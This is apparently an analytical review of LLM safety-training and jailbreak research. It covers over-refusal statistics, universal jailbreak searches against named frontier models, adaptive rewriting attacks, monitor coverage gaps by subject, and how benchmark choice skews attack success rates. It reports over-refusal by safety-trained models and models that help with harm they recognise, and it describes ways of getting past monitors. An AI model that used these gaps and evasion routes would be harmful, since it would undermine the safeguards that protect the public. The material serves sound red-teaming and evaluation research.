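The choice of harmless questions probably explains much of the disagreement, though the teams may also have trained their models differently. Both low figures come from XSTest alone. XSTest can reveal when a model refuses too much, since López-Ávila and colleagues got their 74% on the same 250 questions with the same classifier. But other sets are harder. The version of SAVeR² trained on harmless questions refused 10% of XSTest and 39% of the FalseReject test questions, even though its harmless training questions also came from FalseReject.

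Lee and colleagues also used easier harmful questions. Before any training, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to between 4% and 38% of their questions, depending on the set, compared with 86.9% in the test by Ri and colleagues.

Sun and colleagues present SAVeR² as having low over-refusal. When its training included harmless questions, it refused 22.3% of harmless questions across three sets. That is better than STAR-1's 35.0% but nearly five times the original model's 4.7%. The main safety results for the 7B model match those of a version trained without harmless questions, which refused 47.7%. The version trained with them was a little less safe, at 96.1% compared with 99.0%.

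Comparisons with older methods need care as well. The table shows how DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model did after STAR-1 training in different studies.

| Study | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.0% | about 31% (average of two models) |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | not tested | 36.4% |
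| Lee and colleagues | 47.9% | 2.4% |

STAR-1 barely changed the model in the last row. The main reason is probably that Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters for every method, whereas Wang and colleagues retrained the whole model. The comparison by Chen and colleagues contains the same figures. The new methods in the Lee and Chen papers therefore beat a weak version of STAR-1 that had much less of the full version's benefits and drawbacks.

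The combined error rate in those two papers also gives over-refusal only a quarter of the weight. A model that refused everything would have an error rate of 25%, lower than the untrained distilled 7B model's 43.7%.

None of this undermines Beacon's own results on Qwen3-8B, where both error rates were low and human judges and GPT-6 gave similar figures. Beacon did less well on the distilled 7B model, which still gave harmful answers to 30.9% of HarmBench prompts. It also has not been tested on a harder set of harmless questions like the one Ri and colleagues used, which is an important gap. Without that test, Beacon is good evidence that safety training need not cause crude over-refusal, but not that a model can reliably tell harmful questions from harmless ones near the boundary.

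Harmless training questions seem to consistently reduce over-refusal. They did so in STAR-1, SAVeR², Beacon and the political experiment, usually with a small loss of safety. STAR-1's original 1,000 examples included no harmless questions.

### Harm that the model has to infer

In most of these tests, the prompt contains the harmful request, even if a jailbreak surrounds it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (February 2026) also tests safety-trained models on goals that no part of the prompt states in full. It compares the distilled Qwen 7B model with versions trained using SafePath and STAR-1.

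| Model | Unsafe answers, harm stated | Unsafe answers, harm inferred | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| SafePath | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

An answer counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest score for harm, so 0% does not mean that the model refused every time. Even so, after STAR-1 training the model refused more than a third of the harmless questions that looked dangerous, and gave harmful answers to nearly half of the dangerous questions that did not look dangerous. A model that had learned to react to alarming wording more than to harm would be expected to behave this way.

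SafePath's simple opening carried over to unfamiliar questions better than STAR-1's selected reasoning. Perhaps a general habit of starting with safety applies to any question, while STAR-1's examples mostly teach a model to match a plainly stated request to a rule. But the over-refusal rates come from directly stated questions, so the SafePath model may instead have become wary of prompts that need piecing together.

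GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed harmless goals presented in the same way 95% to 100% of the time, so the failures do not seem to come from difficulty in working out the goal. After reconstructing a harmful goal, the model often failed to treat it as a reason to refuse.

More reasoning made the models much safer. With no filler text, GPT-OSS-120B stayed safe on 72% of inferred requests at low reasoning effort and 92% at high effort. In the longest texts, it stayed safe on 12% at low effort and 63% at high effort. In medium-length texts, GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought showed that it failed to identify the harm in 73% of responses at low effort and 13% at high effort. The share of responses in which it gave a warning but helped anyway also fell, from 20% to 10%.

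This is some of the better evidence that reasoning can help a model recognise unfamiliar harm, and it fits OpenAI's case for deliberative alignment. But the effort experiments did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from general caution, which thinking also produced in GPT-OSS-20B when Ri and colleagues tested it.

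## Whether one jailbreak template works on many questions

Like safety training, a jailbreak template has to work on questions its author didn't have in mind. A wording that gets a model to help with a phishing email may fail on a question about nerve agents. If templates generally failed to transfer in this way, no single template would work across a varied set of questions, and an attacker with a real project would need a new jailbreak for almost every step. This seems roughly true of some leading models but far from true of others.

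### How many questions a template has to unlock

Whether one jailbreak template works on many questions depends partly on what counts as success. Timm and colleagues count a template as successful if it works on at least 75% of the questions in a domain, or 54 of 72.

OpenAI's public competitions are stricter. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions on biological and chemical risks without setting off OpenAI's moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same reward for five questions, and OpenAI (2026) doubled it to $50,000 in July.

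The table shows how often a template would pass each test if it had the same, independent chance of working on every question.

| Chance per question | All five questions | All ten questions | At least 54 of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 75% | 24% | 6% | 56% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A template with a 90% chance of working on each question is almost certain to pass FAR.AI's test, but it would work on all ten of OpenAI's questions only 35% of the time. Each extra question makes a template less likely to pass if it has to work on all of them. With a 75% threshold, a larger set measures the success rate more precisely, so a template with a true rate of 80% becomes more likely to pass. A test with a long list of questions and a required perfect score could therefore easily seem to show that templates fail when questions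 vary.

Assuming independence is also unrealistic. A template that always works on nine of the ten questions and never on the tenth also averages 90%, but no one could win the prize with it.

A real attacker can use more than one template. In 2025 OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts, which is arguably closer to what an attacker needs. If two independent templates each have a 90% chance of working on any given question, an attacker who tries both on every question has a 90% chance of getting all ten answered.

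Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak without using a number. Minor jailbreaks unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks measures universality by degree, scoring a technique on how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Breadth matters partly because many attacks have several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them.

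This distinction mattered in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning of a technique that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for all users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that no tester had found a universal one. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, and a jailbreak that unlocks one very dangerous answer could do more harm than one that unlocks a hundred trivial ones. Anthropic's own scale allows a higher rating in such cases.

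### How FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, which Timm and colleagues tested and wrote up in July 2026, is the most direct test of whether fixed templates work on many questions. It has 360 questions, 72 in each of five threat domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber). Half the questions in each domain are technical and spread evenly over six topics. The biological topics, for example, range from viruses to antibiotic resistance, so a template has to work on fairly varied questions even within one domain.

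The team prepared 1,500 inputs, mostly by adapting publicly known techniques. A program put together 1,000 of them at random. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) chose the combinations for the other 500, but did not tailor them to any model or domain. None of the inputs changed in response to a model's answers.

Trying every input on every question would have taken more than two million responses for four models, so the team tested in three stages.

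| Stage | Questions per domain | Success needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | all 72 | 75% |

An input passed or failed separately for each model and domain, so one that was dropped for cyber questions could still be tested further on chemical ones.

Each stage tests more questions than the last, which removes inputs that passed earlier stages by chance. An input with a true success rate of 30% has a 19% chance of passing the first stage, which has only eight questions, but then only a 3% chance of passing the second. An input with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing the first stage and almost always passes the second. The procedure should therefore have missed few universal jailbreaks among the 1,500 inputs. These figures also show that success on a handful of questions is weak evidence that a jailbreak is universal.

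### Hundreds of universal jailbreaks or none

The results divide the four models into two groups. The table counts each jailbreak once, even if it was universal in several domains.

| Model | Random inputs that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen inputs that were universal (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

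Two older models from the same companies as the bottom pair, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none.

The team describes the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, but the raw counts understate it because the expert chose only half as many inputs. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's inputs were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones; for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 46% compared with 1.8%. Against Grok, most of the templates that one experienced person wrote therefore kept working across a varied set of 72 questions.

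Most of the universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more. The random templates may just be weaker overall, rather than suited to particular subjects. A template with a success rate of about 75% everywhere would pass in some domains and narrowly fail in others, whereas one with a rate of 95% would pass in nearly all of them. Some domains are also better defended than others, and random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology on either vulnerable model.

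Another result suggests that the weaknesses lie more in the models than in the templates. The team ranked the ten combinations of vulnerable model and domain by average success rate, once for the random inputs and once for the expert's. The expert's inputs were much more effective, but the two rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be identical).

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) gives the clearest counterexample to the claim about variety. It reports that a single fixed text raised the model's rate of harmful answers in every domain tested, from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

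*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, warns that finding no universal jailbreak, as with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, does not certify a model as secure. It adds that the team deliberately held some attacks back. Finding none in 1,000 random inputs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The team estimates that its techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a 0.3% rate could mean around 300,000 universal jailbreaks, many of them near-copies of one another. The automated judges also missed some real successes.

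The larger gap is that the team left out methods that revise an attack based on the model's responses. The team excluded them because of their cost, but says they can work particularly well against the best-defended models.

### Fixed wording against tailored wording

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) included such methods and used a much larger set of questions. The study attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories, from hate speech to malware. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

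Six fixed templates, each applied to every request, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and in 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (0.04%). Because the templates failed on almost every request, these results don't show that the variety of questions defeated them. For variety to be the reason, a template would have to work on a decent share of questions and fail on the rest. Even if one template had produced all 80 successes on Opus 4.8, it would have worked on only about 1% of the requests. Most of these templates would probably have failed on a narrow set of questions too.

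A simpler explanation is that the templates were well known and Anthropic had already defended against them. Timm and colleagues expect jailbreaks copied verbatim from public sources to work less well, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. Anthropic patched the technique that prompted the export controls within about two weeks of them, by training a classifier that blocked it in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

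Wording tailored to each request did better than the templates in Franco's study.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite per request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewrites that respond to the model | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The repeated rewrites had several tries at each request, so persistence explains some of their advantage. The single rewrites are a fairer comparison, because they never saw the model's response. They still succeeded about 18 times as often as the templates on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5. (Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, but Franco tested it with a newer attacking model, so the comparison with its predecessors isn't quite clean.)

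None of the tailored results counts as a universal jailbreak, because each success may have used a different text. Varied questions make it harder to reuse one wording, but an attacker who can get an uncensored model to rewrite every request doesn't need a template that works on all of them. Even so, more than 90% of requests failed against the strong safeguards under each of these attacks on all three models.

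### Why variety might defeat a template

A template might work on one question and fail on another for several plausible reasons. Researchers have measured parts of each, but nobody seems to have shown which of them makes templates fail.

A framing may suit only some questions. A fictional setting, for example, might make one request look innocent and another look absurd. Timm and colleagues measured how much individual techniques raised the ASR in the two vulnerable models. Some techniques helped in every domain, while others helped only in some. Franco found that persuasive rewrites worked on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation in Fable 5.1, six times their overall rate. So techniques do transfer unevenly. It is still a conjecture that the fit between framing and question causes this, because Fable 5.1 may be poorly defended against requests about manipulation, whatever their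 framing.

Another possibility is that the harmful content stays recognisable inside the template. Each question brings its own dangerous details, and some may alert the model even if the wording around them is reassuring. Timm and colleagues asked the four models to classify the questions, without a template, as harmful or harmless. Three labelled all 360 harmful, and Grok 4.5 labelled 359 harmful. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the set had no harmless questions and the team counted blocked or refused classifications as "harmful".

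The team also didn't ask the models to classify questions inside templates, so it is a conjecture that the content stays recognisable there. Even if it does, recognising harm is not enough to make a model refuse. Grok 4.5 recognised nearly every bare question as harmful and was still the easiest of the four to jailbreak. The small reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied also identified the harm and then helped anyway.

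The best-supported explanation for why a template might work in one domain but fail in another is that separate monitors cover only some subjects. Timm and colleagues asked questions without a jailbreak and recorded how often each company's interface blocked them before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked all of the plainly harmful biological questions and 94% of the cyber ones, but none of the chemical ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's interface blocked nearly all the biological questions and almost nothing else. Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. For example, Anthropic says that its cyber classifiers for Fable 5 do not cover fraud without a cyber element, which is left to other safeguards or to none. A template that gets a model to help with chemistry may therefore be blocked by a monitor on biology, even if the model would have complied.

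These blocking rates were measured on questions without a template, so it is only an inference that the same monitors stopped the templates. The rates also can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's results on chemistry. Its interface blocked fewer than 3% of the direct chemical questions in either set, yet none of the 1,500 inputs was universal there. Something else must have stopped them, such as the model's own refusals, a monitor triggered by jailbreak wording, or one that checks the answer.

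### When more questions help

A varied set of questions is a real obstacle to a jailbreak template if safeguards already stop the template fairly often, but almost no obstacle otherwise. If a template has an independent 50% chance of working on each question, it will work on ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. If the chance is 99.4%, the highest rate reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it will work on all ten 94% of the time.

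Refusals of direct questions are a poor guide to whether one jailbreak template will work on many questions. Timm and colleagues asked the models each of their 360 questions ten times without a jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful help at least once on one question, and Grok 4.5 on 15. Both models look fairly robust on that test, and a developer who asked thousands more direct questions might have learned little about the hundreds of templates that worked. A developer has to test varied questions inside templates to find out whether variety protects a model.

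Strong safeguards have also so far delayed jailbreaks more reliably than they have prevented them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies described models for which the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although the testers eventually jailbroke every system. Fable 5 may be even harder to jailbreak. According to Anthropic, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on it by June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the company thinks that someone probably will.

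## Why some harmful subjects are better defended than others

How hard a reasoning model is to jailbreak varies greatly by subject. Expert testers can spend hours getting a model to help with biological weapons, then get the same model's help on other harmful subjects in minutes. A model's reasoning ability is much the same across subjects, so if it were the main source of robustness, the differences should be small. The large differences are the best evidence for the view that refusals hold where a company has worked to make them hold, and that reasoning ability matters much less.

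### Hours for biology, minutes for other subjects

AISI argues for this view in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute's testers measure a safeguard by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The table combines times from the report with times Davies gave in a talk on the same work.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older system) | over 7 hours (newer system) |
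| One model, different subjects | about 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The 10-minute attack on the older system was already public, but the testers had to invent one for the newer system. Once they had a jailbreak, it worked about as well on either system. AISI says that its universal jailbreaks draw out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The extra work on defences therefore made jailbreaking take about 40 times as long, but gave little protection once a jailbreak was found.

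The comparison across six months is weaker evidence of progress than it looks because AISI doesn't name the two systems. They may come from different companies, and companies differ by a factor of ten even among recent models. The comparison within one model is more informative because the company, the model's general intelligence and the testers are all the same, so the 30-fold difference must come from something specific to the subject.

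AISI found a weak link between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.3), with more capable models doing slightly better. It measured capability by scores on GPQA, a science test, and robustness by how often selected attacks from a public competition succeeded. A weak correlation across companies could hide a real benefit from reasoning, for example if some companies with very capable models did little safety work. AISI points out that capability can also hurt, because a model may understand a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not, and an attacker can use that language to get past the monitor.

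Effort and reasoning can also work together, since a company can put its effort into teaching a model to reason about biological weapons. AISI credits the progress in biology to extra safety training, real-time monitors and faster repair of newly found jailbreaks, and its example of safety training is deliberative alignment, which works through the chain of thought. The evidence counts against the hope, which Davies says was common when he entered the field, that models would become hard to jailbreak just by getting smarter.

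### The leaderboard by subject

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows a similar pattern in models from 2026. Timm and colleagues estimated how much an attacker using their tools would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosive | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
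| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is the limit of the test, which found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5. If one exists, an attacker would very probably have to spend at least that much to find it. Even at that minimum, biology costs 69 times as much to break as cyber, the next most expensive subject.

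The previous Grok model helps to explain how such a gap arises. The inputs chosen by FAR.AI's expert included ten universal biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one or more, and random search found more against it overall. If better reasoning had closed the biological failures, it should have helped with nerve agents too. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, more likely did something specific to biology, such as adding a monitor or training on biological questions. (Ten is a small number, and if those inputs only just passed the 75% threshold, a fairly modest improvement could have eliminated all of them.)

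The automated judges may exaggerate how much better biology is defended. When FAR.AI staff checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the judges had missed 33% of the real successes in biology but only 11% in cyber. A biological jailbreak therefore probably had to work better than a cyber one to pass the same test. If the misses had been spread evenly, a template that worked on every biological question would have scored only about 67% and would not have counted as universal. They can't have been spread that evenly, because the same judges did find universal biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3.

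DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had no well-defended subject. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested it on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every harmful question asked directly, but under three simple attacks it gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The quickest attack took about 15 minutes because it reused, unchanged, a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

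Open models are generally harder to defend because users can remove the refusals or switch off any monitors in their own copies, and a developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But the model's openness doesn't excuse this result, since Struppek and colleagues attacked it through DeepSeek's own interface, where the company could have screened questions and answers. Any screening there evidently had little effect on questions about biology or any other subject.

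If Claude refuses, an attacker can also switch to a less protected model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems still provide time to adapt, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

### Monitors built for one subject

The simplest explanation for the differences, which FAR.AI's blocking rates suggested, is that some monitors cover only certain subjects. OpenAI describes such monitoring in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety, checks the response and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while the system checks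 it.

A question about forging invoices would not reach the second model, because the classifier doesn't screen for fraud. OpenAI has safeguards for some other subjects, such as one that gathers signs of self-harm or violence across conversations. But someone seeking help with a pathogen has to get past several monitors as well as the model's own refusals, which may be the only obstacle for fraud.

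OpenAI's monitors also check the model's responses, so they may be why the templates failed on chemistry in GPT-5.6 Sol, where the interface blocked almost no questions at the start.

Besides using subject-specific monitors, OpenAI trains Astra itself on separate material for biology and for cybersecurity. It keeps the biological training apart from the training of the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same question. In tests of the model without monitors, the share of safe responses to severe biological requests rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a larger gain on cyber jailbreaks, where the share of requests refused rose from 59% to 91.5%. These results show that a model's own refusals can improve a lot in one generation on a subject its developer has decided to work on. They don't show which subject is safer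 now, because the two tests use different kinds of prompts.

### Legitimate work that looks the same

AISI suggests another reason why biology is better defended. A company can block requests more freely on a subject with few harmless uses, because doing so annoys fewer legitimate users. The number of legitimate requests is a separate difficulty from how closely they resemble harmful ones.

The number matters even for a very accurate monitor. If π is the share of requests on a subject that are harmful, h is the share of harmful requests that the monitor blocks and f is the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is:

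$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a monitor blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 100 on the subject is harmful, about half of the blocks are correct. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, about 99 of every 100 blocks affect legitimate users. These numbers are invented, but a cyber monitor is probably much closer to the second case than a pathogen monitor is, because programming is one of the main uses of language models.

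Harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to learn whether the flaw is serious. The exploit is the same whether its author means to report the flaw or use it. A cautious policy can therefore block a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit under its normal safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers.

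The tasks were the same for both figures. Since the content of a request often doesn't distinguish the two groups, OpenAI decides partly by who is asking. An attacker can get around this by stealing a vetted account, so the company requires extra account security from individual members of the programme. A monitor that judges one conversation at a time would also miss a harmful project made up of individually acceptable steps spread over several sessions or accounts.

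Two specialists rated each of FAR.AI's technical questions, which state no bad intent, for risk of misuse. The reviewers largely agreed on biological, nuclear and cyber questions, but agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where the same materials and procedures have uses in teaching, industry and safety work. For example, a chemist who asks how a toxic industrial chemical spreads may be planning an evacuation. A model can hardly be expected to refuse the right questions when specialists disagree about which ones are harmful.

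The agreement on cyber questions is consistent with the point about exploits, because FAR.AI built its questions to have no plausible harmless use. That seems to be easier to do in cybersecurity than in chemistry. Ordinary cyber requests aren't selected this way and are much more ambiguous.

Harmful questions are also hard to separate from harmless ones in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biological prompts, in which GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, with its safeguards on and no jailbreak. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. FAR.AI had found that Sol's interface blocked every plainly harmful biological question, so the strength of the model's defences in biology appears to depend on how obvious the harm is.

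On the same test, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. The signal detection formula suggests that, in SecureBio's results, Astra was more cautious than Sol but no better at recognizing harm. If OpenAI had only made Sol more cautious, until it refused 4.7% of harmless requests as Astra did, Sol would have refused about 86% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's own biological test is more encouraging, because Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, while caution alone would have raised Sol's share to about 97%.

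Legitimate use can't fully explain the leaderboard. Very few people have a legitimate need for the details of a nuclear weapon, and FAR.AI's specialists agreed that the radiological and nuclear questions were clearly harmful. If companies defended subjects more strongly when doing so disrupted less legitimate work, these questions should be about as hard to unlock as the biological ones, but a universal jailbreak for them costs only $136 in Grok 4.5. Cyber should be among the weakest subjects, yet it is the most expensive after biology in both vulnerable models. Longer answers may account for some of cyber's cost, since the estimates depend on how much text the model produces, but they can't explain why the nuclear questions cost so little to unlock.

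### What companies choose to defend

The nuclear result makes more sense if companies choose which subjects to work on. Timm and colleagues say developers have spent the most effort on biological weapons and offensive hacking. In Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusals are also hardest to break on these two subjects, although hacking is far behind biological weapons.

OpenAI chooses which subjects to defend more strongly by following a written framework that sets levels of dangerous capability. When a model reaches one of these levels in a subject, the company has to add safeguards for that subject before release. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. Astra was the first model to reach the top level, called Critical, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release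 while it built stronger protections. For subjects outside the framework, such as fraud, there is no similar capability level at which OpenAI has to add safeguards.

Making refusals robust can take a lot of computing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single chip would need about 80 years to do this. OpenAI doesn't break the figure down by subject, so it isn't clear whether biology or cyber received most of the effort.

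Commercial priorities probably matter too, though the evidence is thinner. AISI says robustness depends partly on which systems a company chooses to give its most advanced safeguards. Monitors cost money to run, and every false alarm loses a company some goodwill. OpenAI accepted a commercial cost for safety, at least for a while, when it released Astra with safeguards that it expected to create more friction for security workers than it ultimately wants. It planned to loosen those safeguards for vetted users. A company that expects little harm from a subject, or little blame for it, has less reason to accept the same cost.

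These explanations probably work together. A company decides that a subject is dangerous enough to need its own defences, and the amount of similar legitimate work then limits how strict those defences can be. This would explain why biology is better defended almost everywhere, why cyber defences have improved quickly but need a vetting programme, and why a model can remain weak on nuclear questions that almost nobody has a good reason to ask. The evidence is mostly circumstantial, because no study has added the same amount of safety work for two subjects to one model and compared the results.

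### Whether hours measure robustness

AISI's figures depend on the tester as much as on the model, and Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The 10-minute result for the older system, for example, came from testers who already knew an attack that worked. A team that had never seen that attack might have needed hours, which would have made the system look much stronger.

Testers also have different levels of access. According to OpenAI, when AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards, it had access to prototypes of the safeguards, the company's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitoring models' chain of thought. AISI could also switch off some protections to study the others separately. An ordinary attacker has none of this access, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did, so the time its experts took is not an estimate of how long a terrorist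 would need.

Luck could also explain some of the differences, since each jailbreak time seems to come from a single search. If finding a jailbreak were like waiting for a random event, the times for two equally robust models would differ by a factor of at least 40 in about 5% of comparisons and at least 10 in about 18%. So the gap between the two systems released six months apart is unlikely to be chance alone, but the tenfold gap between companies could be.

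The objection matters least for the comparison between subjects in one model, because the same team with the same knowledge needed about 5 hours for biology and 10 minutes for other subjects. The team's prior knowledge may partly explain this gap, if an attack it already knew worked on every subject except biology. Even then, the company would have blocked that attack for biology and left it working for the other subjects.

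FAR.AI's dollar estimates avoid some of these problems because every model faces the same inputs. But they are weak evidence of how a model would hold up against a skilled attacker who invents something new. FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol among its 1,500 inputs. Yet AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI's fixes for the specific attacks AISI reported may explain some of the difference, as may the skill of the testers.

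Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra and could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. This is encouraging, but we can't place it on AISI's scale without knowing how many hours they spent. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because attackers can automate the search. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

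## How question sets and judges shape the measured result

Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, before any extra safety training, gave harmful answers to 35.1% of HarmBench questions. Ri and colleagues tested the same model on the same set and reported a rate of 57.2%. The most likely reason for the gap is that Lee and colleagues counted harmful answers, while Ri and colleagues counted answers that complied with the request, and a model can comply without giving dangerous help.

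An ASR depends on the questions and the judge as well as the model, and the choice of questions and judge can change it more than safety training does. In the comparison of nine defences, ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's ASR by 56 percentage points. Without ThinkSafe, the model's ASR is 79 points lower on AdvBench, a set of simple harmful requests, than on FORTRESS, a set of adversarial requests written by experts.

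### Eight question sets and one judge

Ri and colleagues tested four models on eight sets of harmful questions, with the same judge each time. The table gives the ASR.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 29.8% | 15.1% | 11.9% | 7.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 30.1% | 17.3% | 11.1% | 10.4% |
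| HEx-PHI | 32.0% | 19.6% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| SORRY-Bench | 51.5% | 36.4% | 30.5% | 21.7% |
| HarmBench | 57.2% | 49.4% | 8.9% | 12.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.7% | 68.0% | 47.6% | 23.0% |
| FORTRESS | 91.2% | 88.7% | 51.1% | 44.9% |

The last three models are too close to tell apart on AdvBench, but their ASRs range from 23% to 68% on WildJailbreak. Researchers call a set like AdvBench saturated because most models do so well on it that it no longer separates them. Someone who relied on AdvBench would conclude that Olmo is about as safe as GPT-OSS-20B. HarmBench gives yet another ranking, with Phi-4 slightly ahead of GPT-OSS-20B.

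The average ASR also depends on how the question sets are weighted. Ri and colleagues report an overall ASR of 63.6% for Qwen3-8B. They pool all the prompts, so WildJailbreak's 2,000 prompts count for far more than the smaller sets. Weighting the eight sets equally would give 48.7% from the same data.

AIMS, a Stanford lab that catalogues benchmarks, lists *HarmBench*, *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests* as saturated, although Qwen3-8B fails more than half of HarmBench. AIMS takes its data from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, which uses the questions without any jailbreak and judges the replies with its own classifier. The original HarmBench test combined the questions with 16 attack methods and used a different judge, so two "HarmBench scores" may have little in common except the questions.

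Companies have also been largely free to choose their tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024. Good results on standard benchmarks can also be misleading, since *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) finds that models with such results do substantially worse under attack.

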